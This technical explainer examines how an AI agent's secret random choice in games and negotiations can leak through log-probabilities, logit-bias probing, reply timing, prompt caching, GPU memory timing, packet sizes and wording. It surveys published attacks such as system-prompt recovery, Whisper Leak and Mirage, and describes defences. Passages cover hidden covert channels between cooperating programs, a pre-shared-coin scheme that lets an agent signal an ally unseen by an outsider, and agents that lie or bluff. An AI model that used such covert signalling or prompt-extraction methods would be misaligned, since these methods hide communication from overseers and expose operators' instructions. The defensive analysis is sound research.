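Nazir and colleagues suggest that later tokens help because a model may not reveal parts of its prompt until it has written for a while. Similarly, a draw in private notes might not affect a greeting but clearly affect the first sentence about the game. They also report strong performance at recovering hidden system messages, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which they describe as a harder task.

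The inverter recovered less from the newer Llama 3 Instruct, where it recovered at most 33% of the general instructions, 22% of the coding requests and 5% of the conversations. Nazir and colleagues hypothesize that more thorough safety and instruction training explains the drop.

These experiments didn't test draws, and they differ from the "Ready." case in two ways. The inverters had thousands of probabilities for each token, while an observer of a relayed reply might have only one. But their task was harder, because they had to identify a whole prompt from a practically unlimited set, and a counterparty only has to choose between Left and Right. An observer could also combine the two attacks. Recovering the agent's instructions first, even imperfectly, would let the observer predict its log-probabilities with smaller errors.

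### Getting probabilities that the service does not list

A service that reports only the most likely token can still reveal the probabilities of other tokens if it lets callers adjust the scores. Morris and colleagues describe a method that uses logit bias, a number that many interfaces let callers add to a chosen token's score before the service picks a token. Suppose the most likely first word is "Ready", with a log-probability of −0.105, and the caller wants the log-probability of "Waiting". The caller repeats the request with different biases on "Waiting" to find the smallest one that makes it win. If that bias is 3.0, the log-probability of "Waiting" is −0.105 − 3.0 = −3.105.

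The method is slow for a whole list. If each search takes 15 requests, 4,600 probabilities take 69,000 requests for a single position in the text. An observer deciding between two candidate draws may need only a handful of searches. The observer must send its requests to the agent's model with the hidden notes in place, which is possible only if the operator offers the agent itself as a service.

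A caller that can't see the token probabilities can estimate them by counting replies. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that returns up to 128 alternative replies to one request. If the agent has the draw in its notes, about 115 of the 128 replies will be "Ready." when the draw is Left, and about 102 when it is Right. A caller that guesses Left whenever it counts 110 or more is right about 95% of the time. Many chat products have a button that regenerates a reply, and a user can get the same information by pressing it enough times, as long as the draw stays fixed between attempts.

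### How little a small private state can hide

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, October 2026) gives a theoretical result about what an observer can work out from visible text alone. It studies programs that write one token at a time. At each step, the program can read everything it has written so far, and it may also carry k bits of private state from one step to the next. Arnon and colleagues prove that a program with no private state can closely imitate one that has k bits, using resources that grow roughly as 2^k.

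Suppose an agent privately tosses a coin to choose its move, says "Ready.", and announces the move at the end of the game. To an outsider who has read only "Ready.", the probability that the agent will announce Left is 0.53. A good imitator of the agent has to continue the text with the same odds, so it must in effect have worked out how likely each toss result is, given the text. This is easy because the secret is one bit, which leaves only two possible states to weigh. The computation doesn't make a weak clue stronger, so the probability stays at 0.53. But an agent can't rely on the difficulty of the computation to protect a small secret, because an outsider needs little computation to extract whatever the visible text reveals about it.

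The computation required grows quickly with the size of the state. A choice among 1,000 moves means weighing 1,000 states. A 32-bit seed, the size that Mächtle and colleagues recovered, means weighing 4.3 billion, and a 128-bit seed about 3.4 × 10^38. Arnon and colleagues explain the difficulty with the example of a pseudorandom generator. A program that stores the generator's seed can easily continue its output, but one that has only the output so far seems to have to try every seed. Arnon and colleagues show that the factor of 2^k is unavoidable in the worst case for imitators that estimate the private state from independent samples, though faster methods may exist in particular cases.

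If an outsider can predict everything in the agent's private notes except the draw, there are only two versions to try, however long the notes are.

Arnon and colleagues see a safety benefit in the same limit, because agents with little private state can't set up certain kinds of secret channel with each other. But an agent that has to keep a random draw secret needs more private state, and it can't get that by writing more cleverly.

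### Who can get log-probabilities now

Commercial services have been withdrawing log-probabilities from their newest models. According to OpenAI's reference page, they are still an optional field, off by default, with up to 20 alternatives for each token, but support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they turn off the model's reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for Astra in its September 3 entry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 without mentioning log-probabilities in the announcement, so an operator should check before assuming that they are unavailable.

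Users' tests suggest that support for log-probabilities is inconsistent. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, but that some of them produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Support that can change from one week to the next is a poor basis for a security decision, whether the decision assumes that log-probabilities are available or that they are not.

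Google officially introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in July 2025. Dong's guide to the feature uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and explains that callers can request 1 to 20 alternatives. The evidence for Gemini 3 is weaker because it comes from Google's developer forum rather than documentation. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug and was told that the service was working as intended and no longer returned them for 3.X models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer reported that requests that had worked until that day now failed with a message that the model didn't support the feature.

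The risk is with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can compute every probability. The software that serves these models often has a setting to return the probabilities. An answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Add scores output from TGI* explains that TGI, a program for hosting such models, returns the log-probabilities of output tokens on request. If the host starts it with an extra option, it also returns those of the input tokens, which include the agent's private notes.

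For a closed model, withdrawing the field removes token probabilities from the agent's replies and also prevents the counterparty from getting probabilities from its own copy of the model for comparison. With an open-weight model, the counterparty can still get them from its own copy, so protection depends entirely on keeping the probabilities for the agent's actual replies away from it.

### How the numbers reach a counterparty

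A counterparty that only chats with the agent seldom sees log-probabilities. The service returns them only if requested, and only to the caller, which is normally the operator's software. That software then passes only the text to the counterparty. To get the log-probabilities, the counterparty has to call the model itself or receive them from the operator.

An agent's token probabilities can reach the other side by accident. A program that forwards the service's whole response instead of only the text also sends any token probabilities in it. A debugging panel left open to users shows the same data, as does a log that both sides in a negotiation can read. Two agents built by the same company may exchange complete response records because that was easiest to program.

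A token probability can also leak through how the software uses it. Dong suggests accepting a model's answer only if its probability is above some level, such as 90%, and sending the rest to a person. With a threshold of 85% in the "Ready." example, the reply would go out at once after Left but wait for a human reviewer after Right. The counterparty could then infer the draw from the delay alone, without seeing any log-probability. A confidence score or a warning label next to the reply would also reveal the draw.

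### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is not to request log-probabilities. Most operators don't use them and lose nothing. An operator that uses them to catch doubtful answers or to find where a run went wrong must give them up, at least for replies the model writes while it knows a draw. In the "Ready." example, switching the field off reduces the agent's loss from 1 a round to 0.1, and the remaining loss comes from the weak clue in the wording.

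An operator that needs the log-probabilities can keep them and strip them from everything it relays. Copying only the permitted fields, such as the text, into a new message is safer than deleting the forbidden ones, because the name and position of the log-probability field differ between services and even between two of OpenAI's interfaces. The operator also has to protect the stored copies like the agent's other logs, and keep any thresholds or confidence labels from affecting what the counterparty sees. This mostly takes programming and upkeep.

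Adding random noise to the numbers is a weaker choice. The noise has to be large compared with the gap between the draws, and the table of errors shows that it hides the draw less well in longer replies. With a typical error of 0.2 per token, the observer's accuracy rises from 0.62 after one token to 0.93 after 25. Noise large enough to hide the draw in a long conversation would also make the numbers useless to the people who want them.

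The most complete remedy is to have the public text written without access to the draw:

1. A program makes the draw and keeps it where the model can't read it, as with the Hangman host's word.
2. A separate request gives the model the public conversation and its general instructions, and the model writes the reply.
3. The program sends the reply, and later submits the move.

Because the draw is not in the input, the text and any number the service reports are equally likely whatever the draw was, so their likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Even if the operator published every log-probability with the reply, the counterparty would learn only how the agent tends to write.

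The separation has to cover the draw and everything derived from it. If the first request produces a plan based on the draw, such as "be firm about the price", and the second request includes that plan, the input again contains information about the draw. Including a summary of the private notes causes the same problem.

This arrangement requires an extra request for each message if the agent also has to think privately. For a message as simple as "Ready." the program can send a fixed sentence without calling the model. The leak is harder to prevent when the agent's words have to depend on the draw, as with the agent that bluffs about another buyer. Its operator can withhold the token probabilities but can't remove the clue from the text.

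## Response time

The time an agent takes to answer can reveal its random choice even if the operator withholds every token probability. The counterparty can time the replies without a copy of the model or access to the operator's logs.

### Why one draw takes longer than another

The time between the counterparty's message and the agent's reply is roughly

reply time ≈ F + N / s + C

F is the time the model takes to read its input and produce the first token, N is the number of tokens it writes, s is its speed in tokens per second, and C is the time tool calls take. N includes hidden reasoning tokens, so a very short visible reply can take a long time.

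Suppose the agent's model needs 0.4 seconds to start and writes 50 tokens per second. After drawing Right it writes 80 tokens, which takes 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0 seconds. After drawing Left it writes 110 tokens, because its plan for Left has one more condition to work through, which takes 0.4 + 2.2 = 2.6 seconds. The visible reply can be "Ready." both times, since the 30 extra tokens are about two sentences of hidden reasoning. A 0.6-second tool call that the agent makes only after Left has the same effect. So does a second request to the random number tool, if the model tends to make one when the first number points to Left.

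The times also vary for reasons unrelated to the draw, such as a busy server or a longer phrasing. Suppose the times for each draw follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The counterparty's best rule is to guess Left if the reply takes longer than 2.3 seconds, the midpoint between the two averages, and Right otherwise. The midpoint is 0.3 seconds, or 0.6 standard deviations, from each average, so the guess is right 73% of the time. In matching pennies, the agent then loses 0.45 a round on average.

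How much a reply reveals depends on how long it takes. A reply that takes exactly 2.3 seconds leaves the odds even, while one that takes 2.9 seconds has a likelihood ratio of 4.2 in favor of Left, which makes Left 81% likely.

### Several replies about one draw

If the agent stores its draw and then answers four messages, the counterparty can average the four response times. The average of four independent times has a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds, half that of a single time, while the gap between the mean times for Left and Right is still 0.6 seconds. The counterparty's accuracy rises to 0.88 and the agent's loss to 0.77 a round. With sixteen replies, the accuracy is 0.99.

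If the agent makes a fresh draw each round, the counterparty can't improve its guess by averaging reply times across rounds, because the times in round 1 contain no information about the coin the agent tosses in round 2. With one message per draw, the counterparty's accuracy stays at 0.73 however many rounds they play, though the agent still loses 0.45 per round. Earlier rounds do help the counterparty learn the average reply times of 2.6 and 2.0, since it can sort the old times by move once it has seen the agent's moves. A Hangman host can't make a fresh draw for every message, so a player may average over the whole game.

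Averaging works less well if the errors are not independent. If half of the variance comes from something all the replies share, such as a slow server that evening, four replies give an accuracy of 0.78, and more replies cannot raise it above about 0.80. But a counterparty that can measure the shared part can subtract it.

### What observers have recovered from timing and traffic

The experiments in this part tested how well an observer could guess some hidden fact about a model's input or output. None of them involved a game or a random draw.

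*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studies models that sort a text into one of two classes and then explain their choice. The models tended to write longer explanations for one class than for the other. When Gemma2-9B judged whether two arguments were similar, for example, it wrote more when its answer was "not similar". The attacker sends the model 200 texts of its own and records the answer and token count of each reply. It then picks the token cut-off that best separates the two classes, adjusting for input length, and uses it to guess the class in replies to other users.

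Across twelve tasks, an attack using exact token counts succeeded 63% to 67% of the time against Gemma2-9B, compared with 50% for guessing. Success rose to 79% when the operator's prompt included worked examples with longer explanations for the class that already got longer ones. With reply times in place of token counts, the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time against Gemma2-9B on a local machine and 74.7% of the time against GPT-4o over the internet. If an opponent could predict an agent's fair coin flips that accurately, the agent would lose about 0.5 per round.

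GPT-4o was harder to attack because its speed changed with the load on OpenAI's servers. Its time per token varied by more than a factor of two, and the correlation between token count and reply time was only 0.37, compared with at least 0.987 for the open-weight models. The attacker corrected for much of this variation by sending requests every minute to measure the current speed. A counterparty could do the same if it knew which service the agent used, so an operator shouldn't rely on server load to prevent leaks.

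Zhang and colleagues also found that averaging over more requests helped the observer. In a second attack, the observer used token counts and the lengths of the encrypted texts to guess which of about ten languages a user was translating into. It was right 48% of the time with one request from the user, 66.3% with 10 and 82.5% with 50.

The attacker in this work is a network eavesdropper. The agent's chat partner is better placed because it can read the visible reply, estimate how long text of that length should take to generate, and attribute the remaining time to hidden reasoning or tool calls.

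An eavesdropper learns more if the service streams its replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. For *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or recorded encrypted traffic from 28 commercial models. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, up to 100 times per wording, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations using packet sizes and the time between packets.

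The score averages the classifier's precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic) over every level of sensitivity. A random classifier would reportedly score about 50%. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 98%. Packet sizes were the most informative signal, with averages of 93% to 97% for the different kinds of classifier. Timing alone averaged 70% to 72%, though it reached 85% for one model. Two draws in a game probably produce traffic that differs much less than a question about money laundering differs from a random question, so these scores are weak evidence of how easily an eavesdropper could tell Left from Right. Somebody on the network path, such as an internet provider or a person on the same Wi-Fi, would need many recorded conversations with known draws to use the method on an agent, and would have to pass the guess to the counterparty before its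 binding move.

A program on the same hardware can time the agent's computing without seeing any messages. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who rents one graphics processor (GPU) in a server while the victim's model runs on another. Each GPU has its own memory, but they share the server's main memory. The attacker repeatedly reads a block of its own data from main memory and times each read. The reads slow down while the victim's model is writing a reply, because the model sends a lot of data to main memory, and speed up again when the reply is finished.

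The slowdown lasts longer for longer replies, so an attacker can use it to estimate a reply's length. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the attacker's estimates and the true lengths was 0.99, where 1 would mean that the attacker put all the replies in the right order. When a model's refusals were shorter than its ordinary answers, the attacker could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, so it corresponds to q for a fair coin. If an agent's two branches differed as clearly as a refusal and a full answer, this attacker could win about 0.91 a round.

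The attack requires the model to keep part of its data in main memory and move it steadily. A standard production setup that moved data in bursts did not leak measurably. Even in favorable conditions, the whole procedure failed on about a third of newly started victim processes, mostly because the attacker could not tell where one reply ended and the next began. Song and colleagues also showed that two cooperating programs could use the same effect to exchange 20 bits per second. At that rate, a corrupted program that knew the result of a coin flip could pass it to a neighboring program in a twentieth of a second without using the network.

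Prompt caching, which makes models faster, also creates timing differences. A service that has recently processed a text can reuse the work when another prompt begins with the same text, so the first token arrives sooner. If the agent's private notes say "My move is Left" and the counterparty can send requests to the same service, it can submit the agent's whole prompt through the word "Left" and see whether the answer comes quickly. This requires the counterparty to know everything that precedes the word, and the service to share its cache between customers. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of attack without a defense. The attacker looked for the first token of a private name among 467 candidates and found it in 92.4% of cases on a 14-billion-parameter model, but in only 6.2% on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, where reading the prompt takes too little time for the saving to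 be noticeable.

The other technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it can arrive faster than a less predictable reply with the same number of tokens. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Carlini and Nasr, who used these differences to infer properties of prompts and responses from network timing.

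### Decision times in bargaining

People also leak information through how long they take to decide, and here the evidence does come from games. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023), people bargained over an item whose value only the buyer knew. The seller named a price, and the buyer accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the seller made one more offer, but any profit from it was reduced by a fifth. A buyer who rejected the first price might therefore have been holding out for a lower one.

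Buyers were slower to reject good offers than bad ones. On average, a buyer who valued the item at 60 took longer to reject a price of 40 than one who valued it at 50. The sellers in these experiments used this by lowering their price less after a slow rejection, so a slow buyer might next be offered 30 and a fast one 20. Buyers who knew that the seller could see their response times rejected offers faster, but their times still reflected how much they were giving up. Hurrying also leads to more mistakes.

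Konovalov and Krajbich found little evidence that anybody used response times when they were visible from the start of the experiment. Sellers did use them when the screen displayed the time as a number, or when the players had first bargained without seeing times and were then told that the seller would see the buyer's decision in real time. A software counterparty records the time of every message automatically, so an agent can't expect its response times to go unnoticed.

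A follow-up on real sales, *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025), found the same pattern on eBay, where buyers and sellers took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. The effect was half as strong for rejections. Buyers were less likely to make a counteroffer to a seller who had rejected their offer slowly, even though a slow rejection suggests that the seller was tempted.

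In these studies, response times revealed how much a person wanted a deal, because people took longer when the decision was harder. Someone who follows a coin toss has no such decision to make, and the experiments did not cover players who chose at random. A language model that draws its move at random and then reasons about it is more like the buyers, because it may reason longer about one move than the other.

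### Sending every reply at a fixed time

If the agent draws after its last message, its reply times can't depend on the draw. When it has to draw earlier, the simplest protection is a fixed delay, with software sending each reply a set number of seconds after the counterparty's message. As long as every reply is ready in time, the delay is always the same and the likelihood ratio is 1. Slides for an early version of the bargaining study, *Bargaining, Fast and Slow* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019), list a fixed decision time of 11 seconds for the stage in which nobody was to observe response times. An employer does something similar when it tells all candidates in advance which day they will hear back.

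The protection fails when one branch overruns. The table's example uses 2.6 and 2.0 seconds and assumes that the software sends a late reply as soon as it is ready.

| Sending time | Left late | Right late | Chance that a late reply means Left | Agent's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | – | – | – | 0.45 |
| 2.5 s | 57.9% | 15.9% | 78% | 0.42 |
| 3.0 s | 21.2% | 2.3% | 90% | 0.19 |
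| 3.5 s | 3.6% | 0.13% | 96% | 0.035 |
| 4.0 s | 0.26% | 0.003% | 99% | 0.003 |

A sending time of 2.5 seconds is close to the average reply time and gives almost no protection. At 3.5 seconds late replies are rare, but each one is nearly conclusive evidence that the agent drew Left. If the agent keeps the same draw across messages, the counterparty has many chances to see a late reply. Over 20 messages, an agent that drew Left is late at least once with probability 52%, compared with 3% for an agent that drew Right. The agent loses about 0.49 a round, more than it would lose from a single reply sent with no delay.

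The normal curve also understates the risk of long delays. Real reply times often have a long tail, since a tool call may hang or the model may reason for far longer than usual. The operator should choose the sending time based on recorded times for the slowest branch.

The counterparty may try to cause an overrun. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys inputs that make models do far more work than usual, and cites a report of an innocent-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At 50 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take more than three minutes. A counterparty could look for a question that is hard to answer only if the agent drew Left, such as a detailed question about the other buyer the agent is pretending to have.

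A token limit helps as long as it covers the hidden reasoning. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a resource-intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. A limit on the length of the visible reply is of the second kind and would not stop long reasoning. With a start-up time of 0.4 seconds, 4 seconds leave room for 180 tokens, so a limit of 150 leaves some margin for a slow server. But if the limit cuts off the reasoning only when the draw is Left, the reply may be worse or stranger in that case, and its wording would then reveal the draw.

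The software also needs a message to send when a reply is not ready. If it sends "One moment, please" mostly after drawing Left, the message reveals the same information to the counterparty as a late reply would. Even a message the operator wrote before the draw is safe only if the draw does not affect when the software sends it.

### Doing the same work for every draw

The software can make response time independent of the draw by preparing a reply for each possible outcome. It asks the model to answer as if the draw were Left and, in a separate request, as if it were Right. It waits until both replies are finished, then sends the one that matches the actual draw. The draw affects only which text is sent, so response time has the same probability distribution after Left and after Right, and the other side can't infer the draw from a late reply.

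In the example, two parallel requests are both finished after 2.7 seconds on average, hardly longer than Left takes alone, but they use roughly twice as many tokens. The protection disappears if the software sends the matching reply as soon as that reply is ready.

Writing a reply for every branch takes more computation as the number of branches grows. Two independent two-way draws need four replies per message, and a Hangman host with a list of 100 words needs 100. The method also can't cover actions with outside effects. An agent that emails a supplier after drawing Left can't send the email after Right just to take the same time.

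Another approach is to make the replies equally long. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing an instruction from "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" on three tasks that leaked badly. The attacker's success fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o, but rose slightly with Gemma2-9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%. The effect depends on the model, so an operator has to measure it. Worked examples that gave longer explanations for the class that usually gets short ones lowered the average success on Gemma2-9B to 55%, although one task still leaked at 75%.

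Software can enforce equal length by padding every output to the longest one expected, which makes short replies as slow as long ones. For translation, Zhang and colleagues estimated that padding adds about 13% to the work for two models whose languages need similar numbers of tokens, and 93% for a third model, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for the other languages.

Random delays give little protection if the other side sees many replies about the same draw. In the example, adding a random delay with a standard deviation of 1 second lowers the accuracy of a guess based on one reply from 0.73 to about 0.61. After 25 replies, accuracy rises to about 0.91. The delay also makes every reply slower.

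Operators should also keep token counts away from the counterparty. Services report these counts to the caller, often with hidden reasoning included, and server noise does not blur a difference between 110 and 80 tokens as it can blur a difference in reply times. Zhang and colleagues report 86.9% success against GPT-4o with exact counts and 74.7% with reply times. Removing the count from everything the operator relays has no downside, but the counterparty can still time the replies.

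For an eavesdropper, the sizes of the packets matter too. McDonald and Bar Or tried three remedies for streamed replies, and GPT-4o-mini turned out to resist all of them:

- Random text added to each packet lowered their classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. It disguises the sizes but not the times.
- Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. For most other models this worked much better.
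- Fake packets at random moments lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

An agent in a game rarely needs to stream its replies. If it sends each reply as one complete message, padded to a standard length and at a set time, an eavesdropper has no sequence of packets to analyze.

### Delaying output: the Mirage defense

Yan and Zhang's Mirage is a detailed attempt to hide a time difference by delaying output. It protects prompt caches. A prompt whose beginning is in the cache gets a fast first token, and Mirage makes it look as slow as a prompt that is not:

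1. The software keeps a running estimate of how long uncached prompts take. It fits a straight line, a + b × L, where L is the length of the prompt, and records how far real times stray from the line.
2. From this it sets a target time τ that about 97% of uncached prompts meet, plus a small safety margin.
3. If the first token is ready at time t, the software holds it back by Δ = max(0, τ − t).
4. It delays every later token by the same Δ.

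The fourth step prevents a subtler leak. Suppose the first token is ready after 150 milliseconds, the next ones follow every 20 milliseconds, and the target is 417 milliseconds. If the software delayed only the first token, 13 more would be ready by the time it was released, and they would all arrive in a burst. Delaying every token by the same amount keeps the normal 20-millisecond spacing. The spacing can leak information even when no delay is added, since Yan and Zhang found that a classifier could separate cached from uncached prompts by the gaps between tokens alone. The classifier scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Mirage reduced this to 0.53.

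An attacker who timed each guess 20 times scored 0.96 without the defense and 0.53 with it. Yan and Zhang also tried to shorten the delay by copying the natural spread of slow replies, so that a fast reply would look like a typical slow one. This cut the average delay from 35 milliseconds to 10, but the attacker's score rose to 0.67. They estimated the spread from recent traffic, and the uncached prompts in the attack were slower than that estimate. Only delaying every reply to the slow end worked in every run.

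About 3% of slow replies still miss the target, and a late reply almost certainly comes from the slow group. Yan and Zhang prove that if one reply gives the attacker an advantage of at most δ, then R independent replies give at most 1 − (1 − δ)^R. The advantage here is 2q − 1, which is also the loss per round in matching pennies. With δ = 0.03, an agent loses at most 0.03 a round from one reply, but can lose up to 0.46 from 20 replies about the same stored draw.

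Mirage's default settings would also protect a coin toss poorly. To keep the service fast for ordinary users, Mirage delays responses only from a user's second guess at a sensitive text. This is reasonable for a password or a patient's name, where one guess is almost always wrong and a wrong guess reveals little. But if the secret is Left or Right, a slow answer to "Left" means Right, so one clear timing reveals the choice. Yan and Zhang provide a stricter setting that delays the first guess too. An operator who doesn't control the service can instead put a long random string at the start of the agent's prompt. A cache matches prompts from the first token onward, so nobody who lacks the string can produce a match.

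Yan and Zhang exclude token counts and hardware leaks, but both matter to an agent. Delaying the first token does not disguise a reply that is 30 tokens longer, so the agent's software has to delay the whole reply. Even then, the delay doesn't change the GPU's work, and the attacker in Song and colleagues' study would still see a longer slowdown after Left. Preparing a reply for every possible draw makes the work equal. Song and colleagues propose either putting customers on separate memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to main memory, or making the victim's data transfers always touch the same amount of memory. In their tests, each remedy reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance.

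## Messages sent before the move

The wording of an agent's messages may reveal its random choice even if the agent withholds its token probabilities and sends every reply on schedule. The counterparty can read the messages without a copy of the model or access to the operator's systems.

An agent leaks its choice most plainly by announcing its plan. Models trained to be helpful sometimes do this unprompted. In the diagnosis games of Baldelli and colleagues, Qwen3-32B wrote its secret disease in the open chat. An agent can also reveal its choice by lying about it, refusing to discuss it, or steering the conversation toward subjects that suit its plan.

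### Truth, lies and refusals

Suppose the agent has drawn Left or Right with equal probability in a game like matching pennies, and the counterparty asks, "Will you play Left?" In the table, the counterparty knows the agent's habit.

| The agent's habit | Answer after drawing Left | Answer after drawing Right | Counterparty's accuracy (q) | Agent's loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
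| Always lies | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Lies 80% of the time | No (80%), yes (20%) | Yes (80%), no (20%) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lies half the time, at random | Yes or no, 50/50 | Yes or no, 50/50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always says yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuses if the true answer is yes | Refusal | No | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuses | Refusal | Refusal | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always lies leaks as much as one that always tells the truth, because the counterparty only has to reverse the answer. What matters is how differently the agent talks after the two draws. For a fair two-way draw in matching pennies,

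loss per round = ½ Σₘ |P(m | Left) − P(m | Right)|

where the sum covers every message m that the agent might send. The formula never asks whether a message is true.

A liar wins 1 in a round against a counterparty that believes it. But once both moves are public, the counterparty can see that the answer was false, and an agent that keeps lying loses 1 in every later round. Software can easily record whether each answer matched the move. In the simulated game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents can draw on a history of how well a neighbor's declarations matched what it did next. The game uses that history to measure reputation, but it would work equally well for inferring a consistent liar's real moves.

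Refusals can also leak the choice. An agent that answers harmless questions and declines awkward ones reveals which questions are awkward. It has to refuse every question about its move, even when a truthful "no" would do no harm, just as a press office that neither confirms nor denies reports has to treat false reports the same way as true ones.

Topics and tone are harder to control. Suppose a buyer's agent has tossed a coin to decide whether to walk away after the seller's next price or make one more offer. If it asks about delivery dates 50% of the time when it will make another offer and 30% of the time when it will walk away, the question has a likelihood ratio of 5/3 in favor of another offer. In matching pennies, an agent with a habit like that would lose an average of 0.2 a round. Small differences in wording, like those in response time, also add up over a conversation.

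Reasoning summaries can leak the move despite these precautions. Some products show users a summary of the model's hidden reasoning. When Gemini 3 hosted Hangman, such a summary contained the word GALAXY. Deleting the move from the summary may not be enough. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that the private logs of models in repeated games regularly fall into recognizable strategic patterns, such as worry that somebody will defect first. A reader who recognizes the pattern may be able to guess the move. An operator should relay no summary of reasoning done while the draw was in the model's input.

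### Messages that cannot carry the draw

Messages are safe if they depend only on public information and on randomness that has no connection with the draw. Write D for the draw, Hₜ₋₁ for the public conversation so far, and Rₜ for the separate random numbers used at turn t. The agent's message is then

Mₜ = g(Hₜ₋₁, Rₜ)

for some rule g, and the probability that D is Left stays the same however long the conversation lasts. The proof goes turn by turn:

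1. The opening situation is the same whether the agent drew Left or Right.
2. The agent computes its first message from that situation and Rₜ, so the message is equally probable after either draw.
3. The counterparty's reply depends on what it has seen and on its own choices. It has seen nothing that depends on the draw, so its reply is equally probable after either draw too.
4. The same holds at every later turn. Each message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does the whole conversation.

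The rule has to cover everything the other side can observe, including whether the agent replies at all. If the agent waits until the talk is over to make its random draw, it meets the rule automatically.

The agent must use separate random numbers for its move and its messages. Suppose a program generates one number between 0 and 1 and uses it for both. It plays heads if the number is below 0.5, and opens with "Good luck" instead of "Hello" if it is below 0.3. The counterparty can then tell that the agent drew heads when it says "Good luck", and that tails is 71% likely when it says "Hello". The counterparty guesses correctly 80% of the time, and the agent loses an average of 0.6 a round.

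An agent can meet this condition by having two components, a talker and a player. The talker reads the public conversation and the operator's general instructions and writes every message. The player makes the draw, stores it and submits the move. Information can pass freely from the talker to the player, because the counterparty has already seen the conversation. Nothing may pass back, even through a shared memory, until the counterparty has made its binding move. The separate request that keeps the draw out of the token probabilities is the simplest version of this split.

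Conversation before the move can also shift the player's probabilities. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reports that communication before play makes the strategic behavior of language models more stable. That helps when agents want to cooperate, but in a game that calls for a mixed strategy, steadier behavior is easier to predict. Where it can, the player should derive its probabilities from the rules of the game rather than from the conversation.

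### What the split costs

A talker that can't see the draw is a public-only agent in the sense of Baldelli and colleagues, so it can't guarantee that its answers fit a secret the player holds. A promise such as "I'll play Left" will be false about half the time, so the talker should make no promises about the move.

The split does the most harm when an ally of the agent has to know the draw. Suppose the agent and an ally each go Left or Right, and the counterparty blocks one side. The team wins 1 if the agent and the ally choose the same side and the counterparty blocks the other.

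- If the talker reveals nothing, the agent and the ally each toss their own coin. They choose the same side half the time, and the counterparty blocks the wrong side half the time, so the team wins ¼ on average. No other pair of independent mixes can guarantee more.
- If the agent announces its draw in public, the ally follows and the counterparty blocks that side. The team wins 0.
- If the agent tells the ally in private, the two always match and the counterparty still has to guess. The team wins ½.

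Keeping the ally ignorant halves what the team can win. A public message can't make up the difference if the ally knows no more than the counterparty, because both draw the same conclusions from it.

An agent can publicly tell an ally which side it drew without leaking the draw to the counterparty if the agent and ally share a secret in advance. Before the game, a program tosses a coin and gives both of them the result. On heads, the agent will announce its true side, and on tails, it will announce the other side. The ally knows whether to reverse the announcement. The counterparty doesn't know the coin, so it sees an announcement that is equally likely whichever side the agent drew, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. The agent can still draw late, because the coin is independent of the draw. Each coin works for only one round, since the counterparty can infer it after seeing both the announcement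 and the move. The agent and ally also need a private channel beforehand, and a careless ally can leak the draw.

Cicero, an agent that Meta's FAIR laboratory presented in *Science* in 2022, gave its planned moves to the language model that wrote its messages. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Cicero planned moves for itself and for the player it was talking to, and the model conditioned its message on those moves. This helped Cicero coordinate with allies and keep its messages consistent with its play. It also meant that the model had the plan in its input when writing to a player Cicero might be about to attack.

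The FAIR team added filters that removed nonsense and messages that didn't fit the planned moves. Another filter estimated how the other players would react to a message, and rejected it if it would make the planned moves less successful. A filter like this can stop an outright confession, but its decisions depend on the plan. Suppose an agent is equally likely to attack or keep the peace, and its model proposes "Shall we leave this border empty?" half the time in either case. If the filter blocks the proposal only when the agent plans to attack, anyone who receives it knows that no attack is coming, and its absence raises the odds of an attack from even to 2 to 1.

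### Hinting to an ally in front of an outsider

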